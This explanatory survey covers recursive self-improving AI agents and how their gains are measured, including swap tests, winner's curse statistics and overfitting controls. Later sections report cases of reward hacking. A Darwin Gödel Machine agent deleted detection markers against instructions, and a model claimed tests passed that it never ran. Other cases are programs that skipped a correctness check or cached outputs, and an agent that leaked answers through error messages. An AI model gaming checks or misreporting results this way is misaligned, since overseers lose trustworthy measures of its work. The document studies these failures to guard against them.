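In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues also let the agents edit the rule for choosing parents. The rule started as random choice, and each round the newest agent in the archive selected the parents. In all five runs, the agents soon wrote versions of upper confidence bound, a standard method that adds a bonus to the scores of candidates with few children. Later versions added more bonuses and explored more widely when progress slowed.

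The average score across the two jobs was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the fixed, human-designed rule. None of the differences was significant. The agents could rediscover a textbook method and elaborate on it, but there was no sign that they could beat a good handwritten rule.

A system that can change its improver may also leave it unchanged. On a task called Combat, *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) found that none of the changes a hyperagent kept were to its improver, yet it scored 1.433. HyperDSH, a related system, scored 1.326 with an editable improver and 1.207 with a fixed one. Editing the improver seems to have helped HyperDSH, but the hyperagent scored higher than both versions without keeping any such edits.

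One reason may be that improvements to the improver bring no immediate reward. Suppose the hypothetical coding agent starts keeping notes on its failed edits. It still solves 46 tasks, so it looks no better than its parent, and the notes help only if later versions use them. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) addresses this by splitting the work into two phases. In one, the improver changes how the agent does its tasks. In the other, it uses records of past predictions and results to revise a component that predicts what each change will do.

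Editable procedures can also make experiments harder to interpret. *MetaShare* (2026), which compares a new system with hyperagents, reports that one of its agents switched to a different model for the tasks. A higher score might then come from the new model rather than from better self-improvement. Runs that kept the original model still beat hyperagents in fewer rounds.

### Whether the gains add up

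Since an improver can carry what it has learned to a new subject, successive runs might build on one another. Zhang and colleagues tested this by letting the transferred hyperagents keep modifying themselves while working on maths grading. After 200 rounds, their median score was 0.640, while hyperagents that started from scratch reached 0.610.

The difference is three more correct grades on 100 test problems, which isn't statistically significant. The transfer gave a large head start after 50 rounds, at least compared with an original improver that couldn't change, but the fresh hyperagents nearly caught up when given enough rounds.

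Continued self-modification didn't add much either. Transferred improvers that stayed fixed had already reached 0.630 after 50 rounds, and another 150 rounds with self-modification allowed added only about 0.01. If the gains had been compounding, those later rounds should have produced the largest gains.

Zhang and colleagues reasonably argue that gains are harder to find at higher scores, so a small difference near the top may mean more than it seems. But these systems weren't at the top. ProofAutoGrader scored 0.670 on the same test before any automated editing, and the version that started from it reached 0.700.

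The paper describes the results as support for the possibility of compounding, but says in its introduction that they "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". It lists the fixed tasks, frozen models and fixed evaluation among the limits of the experiments. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that new tasks and better evaluators might sustain it for longer.

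## Measuring whether an improved agent is a better improver

Each round of self-editing changes both the agent that makes the edit and the agent that receives it, so a rising score can't show that an agent has become a better improver. A later gain may be larger only because the agent being edited had a fault that was easier to fix.

Chen and colleagues give an example with two agents, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver adds 0.1 to A's score and 0.8 to B's. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later gain is eight times as large, although the two improvers are equally good. Matching the agents' starting scores doesn't solve this problem, since A and B both start at zero. Running more rounds doesn't solve it either, as long as each agent is modified only by the improver of its own round. Gains may also shrink near the top of a benchmark even while the improver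 gets better.

The direct way to compare an old and a new improver is to give them the same agent to work on, which Chen and colleagues call a swap test. They found four studies that ran one with equal budgets and three that ran one without stating that the budgets were equal. Seven others relied on something like the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed-improver control, which tests only whether a whole run gets better results when the improver is allowed to change.

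### Judging an agent by its descendants

Running a swap test every time a search chooses which agent to build on would take too much compute. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) and the Self-Improving Coding Agent rely on benchmark scores instead. Zhang and colleagues justify this by treating self-improvement as a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and proposed judging an agent by how its descendants perform.

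They call their measure clade metaproductivity, or CMP. A clade, a term from the biologist Julian Huxley, is an ancestor together with all its descendants. For an agent a,

CMP(a) = E[highest U(a′) among all agents a′ in a's clade when the search ends]

Here U is the share of tasks an agent solves, and E is the average over the ways the rest of the search might go. By this measure, an agent that solves 30% of its tasks but will have a descendant that solves 55% scores higher than an agent that solves 45% but whose best descendant will solve 50%.

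Nobody can see the rest of the search in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates CMP from the tests it has already run:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed in a's clade / tests taken in a's clade

If an agent has passed 4 of 10 tests, one child 7 of 10 and another child 9 of 20, the estimate for the clade is 20/40, or 50%. The system tests strong agents more often, which pulls the estimate towards the pass rates of the best agents in the clade. It also adds some randomness to its choice of parent, so that an agent whose clade has had few tests can still be chosen. The system decides separately when to create agents and when to test them, so an agent that keeps failing doesn't use up many tests.

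Wang and colleagues prove that knowing the true CMP would be enough to make the same decisions as a Gödel machine in a simplified setting where only the final agent matters and proofs use no resources. The estimate of CMP is much cruder than the true value.

To find out how well ordinary scores predict the performance of an agent's descendants, they went back through each finished search and found the best score among each agent's descendants, excluding the agent itself. They then measured how strongly that score correlated with the number each system had used to choose parents, giving more weight to predictions based on more tests.

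| Guide for choosing parents | 60 SWE-bench tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Score, as the Self-Improving Coding Agent uses it | 0.444 | 0.274 |
| Score, as the DGM uses it | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Estimated CMP | 0.778 | 0.626 |

A correlation of 0.444 accounts for about a fifth of the variation among agents, and one of 0.274 for less than a tenth. Better coders did tend to have better descendants, but the link is much weaker than is assumed in the DGM's design. Noise may explain part of this, because scores on a few dozen tasks are imprecise, and imprecision lowers any correlation.

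The estimated CMP was calculated without the agent's own results or the branch that contained its best descendant, so it didn't include the outcome it was meant to predict. But its lead over ordinary scores depends on how agents are weighted. When every agent counts equally, its correlation on SWE-bench is 0.512, not far above the 0.444 and 0.406 for ordinary scores. On Polyglot it is 0.873, well ahead of ordinary scores.

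The new guide also led to slightly better agents. From the same starting agent and with up to 800 tests each, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the DGM 53.3% and the Self-Improving Coding Agent 50.0%. The first two differ by only two tasks, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent's search broke down before it had used half its budget. The order was the same on Polyglot, at 30.5%, 27.1% and 25.4%. The saving in computing was clearer, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench and the DGM used 1,231.

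In a longer run of 8,000 tests, the score on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, the final agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor. SWE-agent, a leading hand-designed agent, solved 39.6% with the same model.

CMP is a sensible guide for a search whose goal is the best final agent, but it doesn't isolate skill at improving, because agents pass on their code as well as their editing ability. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and can only produce copies of itself has a CMP of 50%. One that solves 20% and will reach 45% through its descendants has a lower CMP, although it is the better improver. Liu and colleagues add that these estimates depend on the search that produced the descendants. An agent with many children has more chances to produce a good one, and its grandchildren's performance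 depends partly on the children that edited them.

### AIDE² and its two models

AIDE², which Weco AI released in September 2026, comes closer to measuring improvers because its tasks are improvement jobs. Some involve training machine-learning models, and others are optimisation problems like those in programming contests. A third group asks the agent to improve the prompts, memory and feedback loops of another AI system, which is much like the outer loop's work. Equal budgets and private grading keep the comparison fair.

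The two loops use different models. The agents under test run on Gemini 3 Flash, and the hand-built agent that edits them runs on Claude Opus 4.7. Testing an agent costs far more than writing it, so Srikanth and colleagues used the stronger model only for writing. At these budgets, Gemini also did at least as well on the tasks as the more expensive models they tried.

Over 99 proposals, the best agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The hand-built agent, the product of two years of work at Weco, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Using a stronger model, an agent had therefore produced another that was better than itself at the inner loop's job. That is one step of the kind Good imagined, on a narrow set of tasks, but his argument also requires the new agent to be better at editing agents.

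### The pace of the accepted rewrites

Overall, the loop did not accept rewrites more often as the run went on. It accepted them at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, after waits of 2, 4, 22, 11, 8, 16 and 22 steps. The waits shortened between steps 28 and 47 and then lengthened again, and five of the seven acceptances came in the first half of the run.

This is weak evidence either way about the editor. Each accepted rewrite raises the grade the next one has to beat, so an editor of constant ability would probably get rewrites accepted more slowly over time. A faster pace wouldn't have shown compounding either, because the same hand-built agent wrote all 99 proposals.

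Seven acceptances are also weaker evidence of improvement than they seem. Chen and colleagues calculate that if all 99 proposed rewrites were exactly as good as the starting agent and their scores differed only by chance, a rule like AIDE²'s would still accept about four. Under the same assumptions, it would accept seven or more in roughly one run in nine. Two repeat runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

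Luck probably accounts for fewer than four of the seven acceptances, since some proposals were clearly worse than the best agent so far and had little chance of being accepted by mistake. For example, one that held tournaments judged by a language model scored 0.090 below the best agent. Measuring how much the agent really improved requires tasks from outside the search, because the number of acceptances doesn't show the size of the improvement.

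### Four held-out benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues ran the starting agent, the agents from steps 47 and 85, and the hand-built agent on four such benchmarks. ALE-Bench uses contest problems, MLE-Bench uses Kaggle competitions, and FML-Bench uses machine learning research code. The fourth task, improving the core of a physics-based forecasting model, uses data from WeatherBench 2 and is unlike anything in the search. The table gives each score with its standard error.

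| Benchmark | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 (final) | Hand-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four tests by more than the errors can easily explain, which is good evidence that the loop improved something general. It clearly beat the hand-built agent only on ALE-Bench. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the two are too close to tell apart. The weather result looks large, but it comes from one task with three runs per agent. In all three runs, the evolved agents found the same family of changes to the weather model's numerical methods, while the starting and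 hand-built agents each found something comparable at most once.

The held-out scores also rose more slowly later in the run. Nearly all of the gain on three of the benchmarks came by step 47, and only ALE-Bench improved clearly after that. The last two accepted rewrites, at steps 63 and 85, added much less than the first five.

The new scaffold raised ALE-Bench scores with Gemini and with two other base models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The gains on MLE-Bench were smaller, and with Fable 5 the difference was within one standard error.

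### What the final agent changed

The starting agent always built on the highest-scoring solution. The final agent labels each solution with one of five strategies, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite". Most of the time, it picks a strategy with an upper confidence bound rule, the textbook method that hyperagents also rediscovered, and extends the best solution with that label. Every five steps, it takes the best solution overall and continues it under a different strategy, so that it can keep working on a good solution when the approach that produced it has stalled.

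It also manages its prompts better. The starting agent put the full history of earlier attempts into each prompt for a draft or improvement, and some of its runs ended when the history no longer fit in the model's input. The final agent includes only a short summary, plus up to three recurring error messages if at least 15% of its attempts have crashed. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench. With a fixed budget, shorter prompts can allow more attempts.

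Some changes to the agent had no effect. For example, a new rule penalises solutions whose scores look like lucky outliers, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it over the held-out runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose. They acknowledge that it is unclear which parts of the final agent matter.

One change affected how a task was graded. The task's scoring script crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues stress that the loop repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the patch also made it easier for later agents than for earlier ones to score well on that task, so part of the rise from 0.703 to 0.778 may reflect the repair rather than better solutions. This is another reason the external benchmarks are more reliable.

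The final agent was also less prone to reward hacking, although nobody had selected for this directly. In this test, agents wrote faster versions of small programs for graphics chips and saw only how fast each program ran on its own. Srikanth and colleagues then put the programs into the training code of real models and counted a case as reward hacking if most of the apparent speed-up disappeared there or the program crashed. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at step 85, compared with 39% for the hand-built agent.

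These rates correspond to about 21, 15 and 12 cases out of only 38. The fall from 21 to 12 is probably real, but the final agent beat the hand-built one by just three cases. Grading on private data may have favoured agents whose solutions hold up outside the visible test, and one accepted change added a reminder to the model that a private test exists. Nobody has tested which rewrites caused the fall.

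### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues argue that an improved agent should take over the outer loop only if it drives it better than the agent that produced it. They check this with a swap test, which they call the ignition test. They took AIDE₄₇, the best agent from the first half of the run, and had two editors, AIDE₄₇ itself and the hand-built agent, try to improve copies of it. Each editor had three independent runs of 50 steps.

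The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ as the editor and 0.782 with the hand-built agent. The average came close to its final level after about 20 steps with AIDE₄₇ and about 40 with the hand-built agent, so AIDE₄₇ may be a faster improver, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. With three runs per editor, a standard statistical test would reliably detect only a difference of at least about three times the normal variation between runs.

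The test also compares AIDE₄₇ with a hand-built agent that is stronger than AIDE₀, the agent AIDE₄₇ descended from, at least by grade (0.749 against 0.703). Comparing AIDE₄₇ with AIDE₀ would show whether the loop had improved its own ability to improve. If AIDE₄₇ can match the hand-built agent as an editor, it may well be a better editor than AIDE₀, but no one has compared AIDE₄₇ and AIDE₀ as editors.

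There may also have been little room for improvement. The main run had continued from AIDE₄₇ with the hand-built editor and finished at 0.778, almost the same as both averages in the ignition test. If about 0.78 is close to the limit for this model and these budgets, even a better editor could not have scored much higher. A weaker starting agent would make the test more sensitive.

### SelfSearch and its control

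The AIDE² loop selects agents for improving other code. SelfSearch, which Yang and colleagues tested with 2026 models, has agents learn from records of their self-editing. Each record contains the agent's reasoning, its tool use and results, and the changes it made.

Two lines of agents run side by side for ten generations. One line is instructed to add new abilities, and the other to find better ways to change course when a plan fails. Agents in both lines read the records of both. Versions are not selected by score, so each new version becomes the next editor.

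In the fixed-improver control, the original agent read the same kind of records and edited the latest version in each lineage, so changes could still accumulate. The table shows the share of 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the final agents solved.

| Models | Line | Starting agent | Fixed improver | Full SelfSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | New abilities | 75.0% | 73.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | Changing course | 75.0% | 75.8% | 75.0% |
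| GPT-5.6 | Average | 75.0% | 74.6% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | New abilities | 81.7% | 82.5% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | Changing course | 81.7% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 | Average | 81.7% | 83.8% | 86.7% |

On average, before rounding, self-editing beat the fixed improver by 1.7 points with the GPT models and 2.9 with the DeepSeek models. These differences are small for a test of this size. On a random sample of 120 tasks, the score of an agent that really solves 75% of such tasks has a standard error of about 4 points, falling to about 3 for an agent that solves 87%. The comparison is somewhat more precise because all the agents attempted the same tasks and each average covers two agents. But each average comes from a single search, and a second search might have produced quite different tools. Yang and colleagues say that further work should check how consistently the gains appear across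 independent searches.

In another control, agents edited themselves without seeing the records. Their averages were 74.2% and 83.8%, almost the same as with the fixed improver. Both the records and the changing improver may help, as Yang and colleagues suggest, or both differences may be mostly noise.

The code history is better evidence that the agents improved as editors. In generation 6, one GPT line wrote a tool for reading the long records of earlier editing sessions. In the next generation, that line used the record reader to study how the other line had built a text-search tool, then copied the search tool and its tests. Later generations of both lines limited the length of the record reader's output, added filters and linked each result to the action that had produced it.

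The final GPT agents did not use this reader on any of 269 benchmark tasks. It may have made them better at improving themselves, but it couldn't have directly raised their benchmark scores, so a search that selected only by score would not have favored keeping it. A tool that looks useful for editing may not lead to better edits, and only a comparison with an editor that lacks it could show whether it does.

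### An experiment that could settle the matter

A larger and fairer swap test would be decisive. It would compare an original improver with one that had evolved from it through self-editing. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends freezing both before the comparison and keeping the data used to develop them separate from the held-out tasks. Otherwise an improver might change during the test or benefit from earlier exposure to the tasks.

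Each improver would then work on identical copies of several starting agents, because an evolved improver may do well only with the agent it developed alongside. At least one starting agent should come from outside the search, so that neither improver has an advantage. All should have plenty of room to improve and no trivial fault, such as the wrong answer format that made the transfer results for hyperagents hard to interpret.

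Budgets would have to match in money, including the cost of failed candidates and testing. Matching the number of proposals isn't enough, since one improver may spend ten times as much on each. The researchers should also decide in advance how to measure success, because the score at the end of the budget and the cost of reaching a given score measure different things. In the ignition test, neither editor had an advantage at the end points, but AIDE₄₇ seemed to have one in the number of steps. Choosing the measure after seeing the results would make it too easy to find an advantage.

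The number of runs depends on how much they vary. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, a common rule of thumb gives the number needed for each improver as

n ≈ 16 × (σ / δ)²

If final scores vary by 3 points from run to run and a 2-point difference matters, each improver would need about 36 runs. That would be very demanding for a system like AIDE², whose main run took eight days, but it is affordable for SelfSearch. A full search with the DeepSeek models cost $4.03, and testing both final agents on 120 tasks costs about another $4, so the 72 searches needed to compare two improvers would cost around $600. Using several starting agents would multiply that, but the total would still be modest.

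If the evolved improver did better, a further comparison could show whether its advantage came from accumulated knowledge or a better procedure. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a control that withholds an improver's accumulated knowledge but keeps the improver itself. For a coding agent, this would mean deleting its saved notes but keeping its new tools. If the advantage disappeared, the agent would have learned useful facts about earlier repairs, but would not necessarily have a better procedure for making new ones.

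One win would establish that the evolved improver is better than the original, but compounding requires this to keep happening. Call the original improver I₀, a later version I₁ and a version that descends from I₁ through further self-editing I₂. Let G be the average gain that an improver produces from the common starting agents. The result to look for is

G(I₂) > G(I₁) > G(I₀)

The size of the gain in each round also matters. Liu and colleagues report that the updated improver in MetaRSI-v1 led the original by 2.3 points in the second round and by 5.5 at the end of the fifth, so its lead grew by only about one point per round after the second. By then the two improvers were working on different agents, so the slower growth may come from the agents rather than the improvers. Testing this would require saving the improver from each round and giving them all the same agent to work on.

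## How candidates are scored, and how scores mislead

Improvers are compared by their scores, and a loop that keeps the highest-scoring agents will also keep agents that benefit from flaws in the scoring. An agent can score high because it is good, because it was lucky, because its edits suit only the benchmark's tasks, or because it found a way to raise its score without doing the work.

### The luckiest of a hundred candidates

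Suppose a loop produces 100 candidates that are all equally good. Each would solve 50% of tasks in the long run, and the loop tests each one on 60 tasks. Some will solve more than 30 by chance and some fewer. The standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065

or about 6.5 percentage points. If the results are independent, the highest of 100 scores lies on average about 2.5 standard errors above the middle, so the best candidate will appear to solve

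50% + 2.5 × 6.5% ≈ 66%

The loop reports a gain of 16 points although nothing has improved. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Testing the winner again on 60 new tasks corrects the error, since its expected score is back at 50%. But if the loop retests the top ten and reports the best result, it again picks the luckiest candidate, and the expected score is 60%. The final measurement therefore has to use tasks held out from every round of selection. A larger selection test also reduces the error, but slowly. With 240 tasks each, the best of the 100 identical candidates would still appear to solve 58%.

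Real candidates differ, so selection does find something. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of s around the average, and the standard error of the test is e, then

true lead of the winner ≈ measured lead × s² / (s² + e²)

Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much of a prize animal's advantage its offspring will inherit. With s = 3 points and 60 tasks, the winner would appear to solve about 68% of tasks but would really solve about 53%. It would be better than the average candidate, but more than four fifths of its apparent lead would be luck.

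Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best if it beat the current one. They then scored the final instructions on 600 tasks that the loop had never used. When the loop used 16 tasks to choose between versions, its own score was 13 to 20 points too high, compared with 1 to 5 points when it used 256. In one set of 16-task runs, where the model sorted bank customers' questions by topic, the loop's score rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the unused tasks fell slightly.

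Luck matters more when most proposals are bad, as they were here. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of new versions really improved on the current one. A version that scored well by luck may also be hard to replace, because later candidates have to beat its inflated score.

Hu and Tang correct for this by scoring the first and last versions on 64 tasks kept out of the loop. This added about a tenth to the amount of testing in the 16-task runs and removed the bias on average. Single estimates were still off by about 6 points, as much as a typical gain, and measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred tasks. Agents that write and run code probably need more tasks, because their results vary more between attempts than the short answers in this experiment.

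### Gains that stay on the benchmark

Repeating a test exposes lucky gains, but some misleading gains appear on every run. Suppose the invented coding agent, now solving 46 of its 100 tasks, reads the logs of its failures and finds that three of them come from a project with an odd way of naming test files. It adds a line about this to its own prompt and solves 49. Running the same tasks again will confirm the gain, but the line won't help with next month's bugs, which come from other projects.

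An improver can overfit to a reused benchmark because it writes later candidates in response to earlier results on the same tasks. Standard statistical tests assume this hasn't happened. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) distinguish this overfitting from the errors that come from picking the best of several candidates or testing over many rounds, which would occur even with fresh tasks each time.

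*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed how large the effect can be. The researchers let a search edit the scaffold of an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, using 120 tasks from a legal benchmark. They then tested the final scaffold on 40 other tasks from that benchmark and on three other benchmarks of professional work. The table includes their method, RRSI (Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement), which restrains the search. Tokens are the units of text a model processes.

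| Scaffold | Legal tasks used in the search | Other legal tasks | Average of three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| After unrestrained search | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| After RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The unrestrained search gained 3.4 points on its own tasks, 2.0 on held-out legal tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.6 on other benchmarks. The held-out tasks therefore revealed only part of the problem, probably because they share the benchmark's format and grading method. Four published search methods did no better on average. One of them, HarnessX, gained 2.4 points on the legal tasks and nothing on the other benchmarks. Bhavsar points out in *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the gains in HarnessX's own paper, which averaged 14.5%, were all on tasks it had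 optimised against.

Agents can score lower on held-out tasks because those tasks are harder, even without overfitting. On the payment-data benchmark that Yoo and colleagues used, the agent produced by GEPA solved 47.3% of the questions in the search set and 39.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 8 points. An unoptimised stock agent scored 20.7% and 16.0%, a gap of 4.7 points. The agent produced by Yoo and colleagues' own optimiser scored 95.3% and 91.3%, a gap of 4 points.

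Optimising for benchmarks can produce gains that extend beyond them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to improve several safety benchmarks at once, and the best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark. Using several benchmarks probably helped, because a trick that works on one may be useless on the others.

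### How RRSI restrains the search

RRSI applies regularisation, the usual guard against overfitting in machine learning, to scaffold edits. The improver may still change any part of the scaffold, but it can make only a few separate edits at once. In round t of T, the limit is

b = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × (1 + cos(πt/T)) / 2

rounded to a whole number. In the legal run this fell from three edits at the start to one at the end. A candidate with many edits has more ways to fit the benchmark by accident, and if its score rises, nobody can tell which edit was responsible.

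In RRSI, a separate model reads each candidate's code before it runs and rejects edits that mention particular tasks, names or answers. Rejecting these edits before scoring keeps them from getting inflated scores that would lead the search to build on them. RRSI also measures noise by testing the unchanged starting scaffold several times. A gain smaller than the variation between these tests gets little or no credit, and the search rejects any candidate that scores below the best so far by more than that variation.

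The more a candidate improves the score, the more extra tokens it is allowed to use. In the coding version, a candidate with seven more successful attempts could use up to 185% more tokens, while one with a single extra success could use only 35% more. If edits to a part of the scaffold bring no gain for several rounds, RRSI prompts the improver to remove those edits.

RRSI scored 2.3 points lower than the unrestrained search on the tasks it was optimising and 3.3 points higher on the other benchmarks, while using about 36% fewer tokens per attempt. Both halves of the method contributed. Without the limits on proposals, the average on the other benchmarks was 41.9, and without the limits on acceptance it was 41.0.

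Language models graded all of this professional work, so a scaffold might have gained by learning to write in a style that such models rate highly. A separate run on engineering design makes it less likely that this explains all of the gain. Simulators graded that work, and the score on a benchmark outside the search still rose by 4.3 points. After a search on command-line tasks, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only 1.8 points, which could be chance.

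A related method, SkillEvoReg, hides random parts of an agent's written instructions while the agent practises. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) compares this to dropout, which switches off random units of a neural network during training so that it doesn't rely on particular combinations of them.

### Demanding more evidence each round

Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, limits how much information from the test reaches the search. It gives the improver one set of data to work from and uses another to decide what to accept. From the second set, the improver receives only the identity of the accepted candidate, if any, without scores or failed tasks.

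The improver can still adapt to those decisions, but the number of possible sequences is limited, and REUSE allows for all of them. Let K be the number of candidates per round, p the number of acceptances so far, and α the acceptable chance of making even one mistake in the whole run. In round t, REUSE accepts a candidate only if its lead over the current version would arise by luck with a probability below

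δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p acceptances in the earlier rounds. (In practice the limit is somewhat stricter, because REUSE reserves part of δ for estimating the size of the gain.)

With α at 5% and eight candidates per round, δ starts at about 0.16%. The invented agent's first step raised its score from 40 tasks to 46, with 14 results changed. Luck alone would produce a gain at least that large 9% of the time, so REUSE would have rejected it. By round 100, after three acceptances, δ is about 4 in 10 quadrillion. A candidate could pass only by solving more than 50 tasks that the current version fails, without failing any that it solves. That is practically impossible on a benchmark of 100 tasks, so this kind of guarantee needs a very large test set.

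Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on predicting the type of forest on a plot of land, a task with plenty of data. A small Qwen model proposed changes to a prediction program for 200 rounds, and they repeated the search 30 times. With 2,000 examples for deciding which changes to accept, keeping the best candidate accepted about 390 changes, 75 of which brought no real improvement. For the worst method, 20.7% of accepted changes brought no real improvement. REUSE accepted about 96 changes and made no such mistakes.

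Yet the final programs were almost equally good, presumably because most of the bad changes did little harm. Accuracy rose by 7.02 points with REUSE and 7.04 with the simple rule. Hu and Tang similarly found that none of the stricter acceptance rules they tried produced better final instructions than keep-if-better. In these experiments, statistical rules made the record of improvements more trustworthy without making the final product better. An agent that edits itself might benefit more from such rules, since a bad change can also damage its later edits, but neither experiment tested that.

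### Raising the score without doing the work

An overfitted agent still does the tasks in its benchmark, whereas an agent that hacks its reward raises its score without doing the work the score was meant to measure.

Zhang and colleagues set the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in its own agents. When its input grew very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and an imaginary result. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, the team's code added markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

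Over 150 rounds, one line of agents made real progress and reached 1.67 out of 2, partly by removing imaginary tool use from the output. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had deleted the code that added the markers the detector looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone. A search that used only the score would have ranked this agent above those that had made real progress. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detection code while the agents edited themselves. This didn't prevent the cheating, but they report that it was more common when the code was visible.

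Scores for graphics-chip programs have often been misleading. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that searched for faster versions of these programs, and reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers soon found that some of the results were wrong. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the check for correct output.

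The company Recursive had similar problems with the automated research system it described in 2026. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports attempts to game all three of the system's benchmarks, especially the one for graphics-chip code. Some submissions stored outputs instead of computing them, kept information from one run to the next, or exploited the way the benchmark measured time. In response, Recursive made its automatic checks stricter as the system became better at searching.

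Error messages can leak answers too. Bhavsar describes an agent in a benchmark called the Meta-Agent Challenge that had to build a program for a task it couldn't solve. It built one designed to crash with the answers in the error messages, then submitted those answers. Any loop that lets agents study their failures is vulnerable to this, because the detailed logs that help an agent find a real fault may also contain the expected answers.

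Reading what the model writes while it works can reveal some of these cases. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that in 72% of reward-hacking episodes, the model's written reasoning explicitly justified the exploit, often as legitimate problem-solving. The other 28% had no explicit justification, so it is also useful to test the agent under conditions it hasn't seen. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compares the scores agents work towards with their performance on separate, more realistic tasks, much as the AIDE² team did with its graphics-chip programs.

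### An evaluator that changes with the agents

Hidden tests and stricter thresholds protect a fixed evaluator, but a search can still produce candidates that improve beyond what it can measure. For work such as writing a scientific paper, there may be no benchmark at all.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator improve during the search. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep evolving because their competitors do. In the coding version, one agent writes code and another reviews it. The search uses the reviewer's verdicts, along with ordinary tests, to choose which coding agents to build on.

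The search runs in stretches called epochs. The reviewer stays the same throughout an epoch, so every coding agent faces the same standard. Meanwhile, the search develops rival reviewers and scores them on a fixed set of patches already accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current reviewer only if it has the best score on that set. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old reviewer, because scores from different reviewers can't be ranked together. Cambridge Machine Learning Systems Lab's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) compares this to a good teacher keeping the level steady until the pupil masters it, then raising it.

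On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the final coding agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks. An agent from a similar search with a fixed evaluator passed 75.0%, and the same model without any evolved scaffold passed 68.8%. The reported percentages are all consistent with a test of 112 attempts. If so, the final agent passed eight more attempts than the agent from the fixed-evaluator search, and some of that lead may be luck.

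A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the scientific papers produced by the evolved writer, against 21.8% for the writer from the fixed search. No human reviewer saw any of the papers. One of the four AI reviewers came from the same system, but the evolved writer also did better with the other three.

Reviewers can also become too lenient. The reviewer from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. In the Red Queen system, new reviewers therefore earned extra credit for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. This produced a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the real decisions. But the method treats every AI-written paper the previous reviewer accepted as a mistake, and some may have deserved acceptance.

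### Who may change the evaluator

Commentators disagree about whether any of this should happen inside the loop. Bhavsar says a system must never edit its own judge. Schmid, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, agrees that the system and its judge must stay separate for now, because agents could otherwise inflate their own scores. *BioMed Harness* (2026), which applies RRSI to an agent for cancer-related blood tests, also keeps its evaluation rules out of the agent's reach.

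But Schmid also thinks that a system whose evaluator never changes isn't really recursive, and that the missing step is a system that makes its own tests harder without learning to cheat on them. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, Iacob argues that an agent can only get as good as the test that scores it. This is right about the search, which can't rank two agents by score once both have full marks. It is too strong if it means that an agent's ability stops where the test does, because a tool that helped with the last benchmark task may also help with harder ones.

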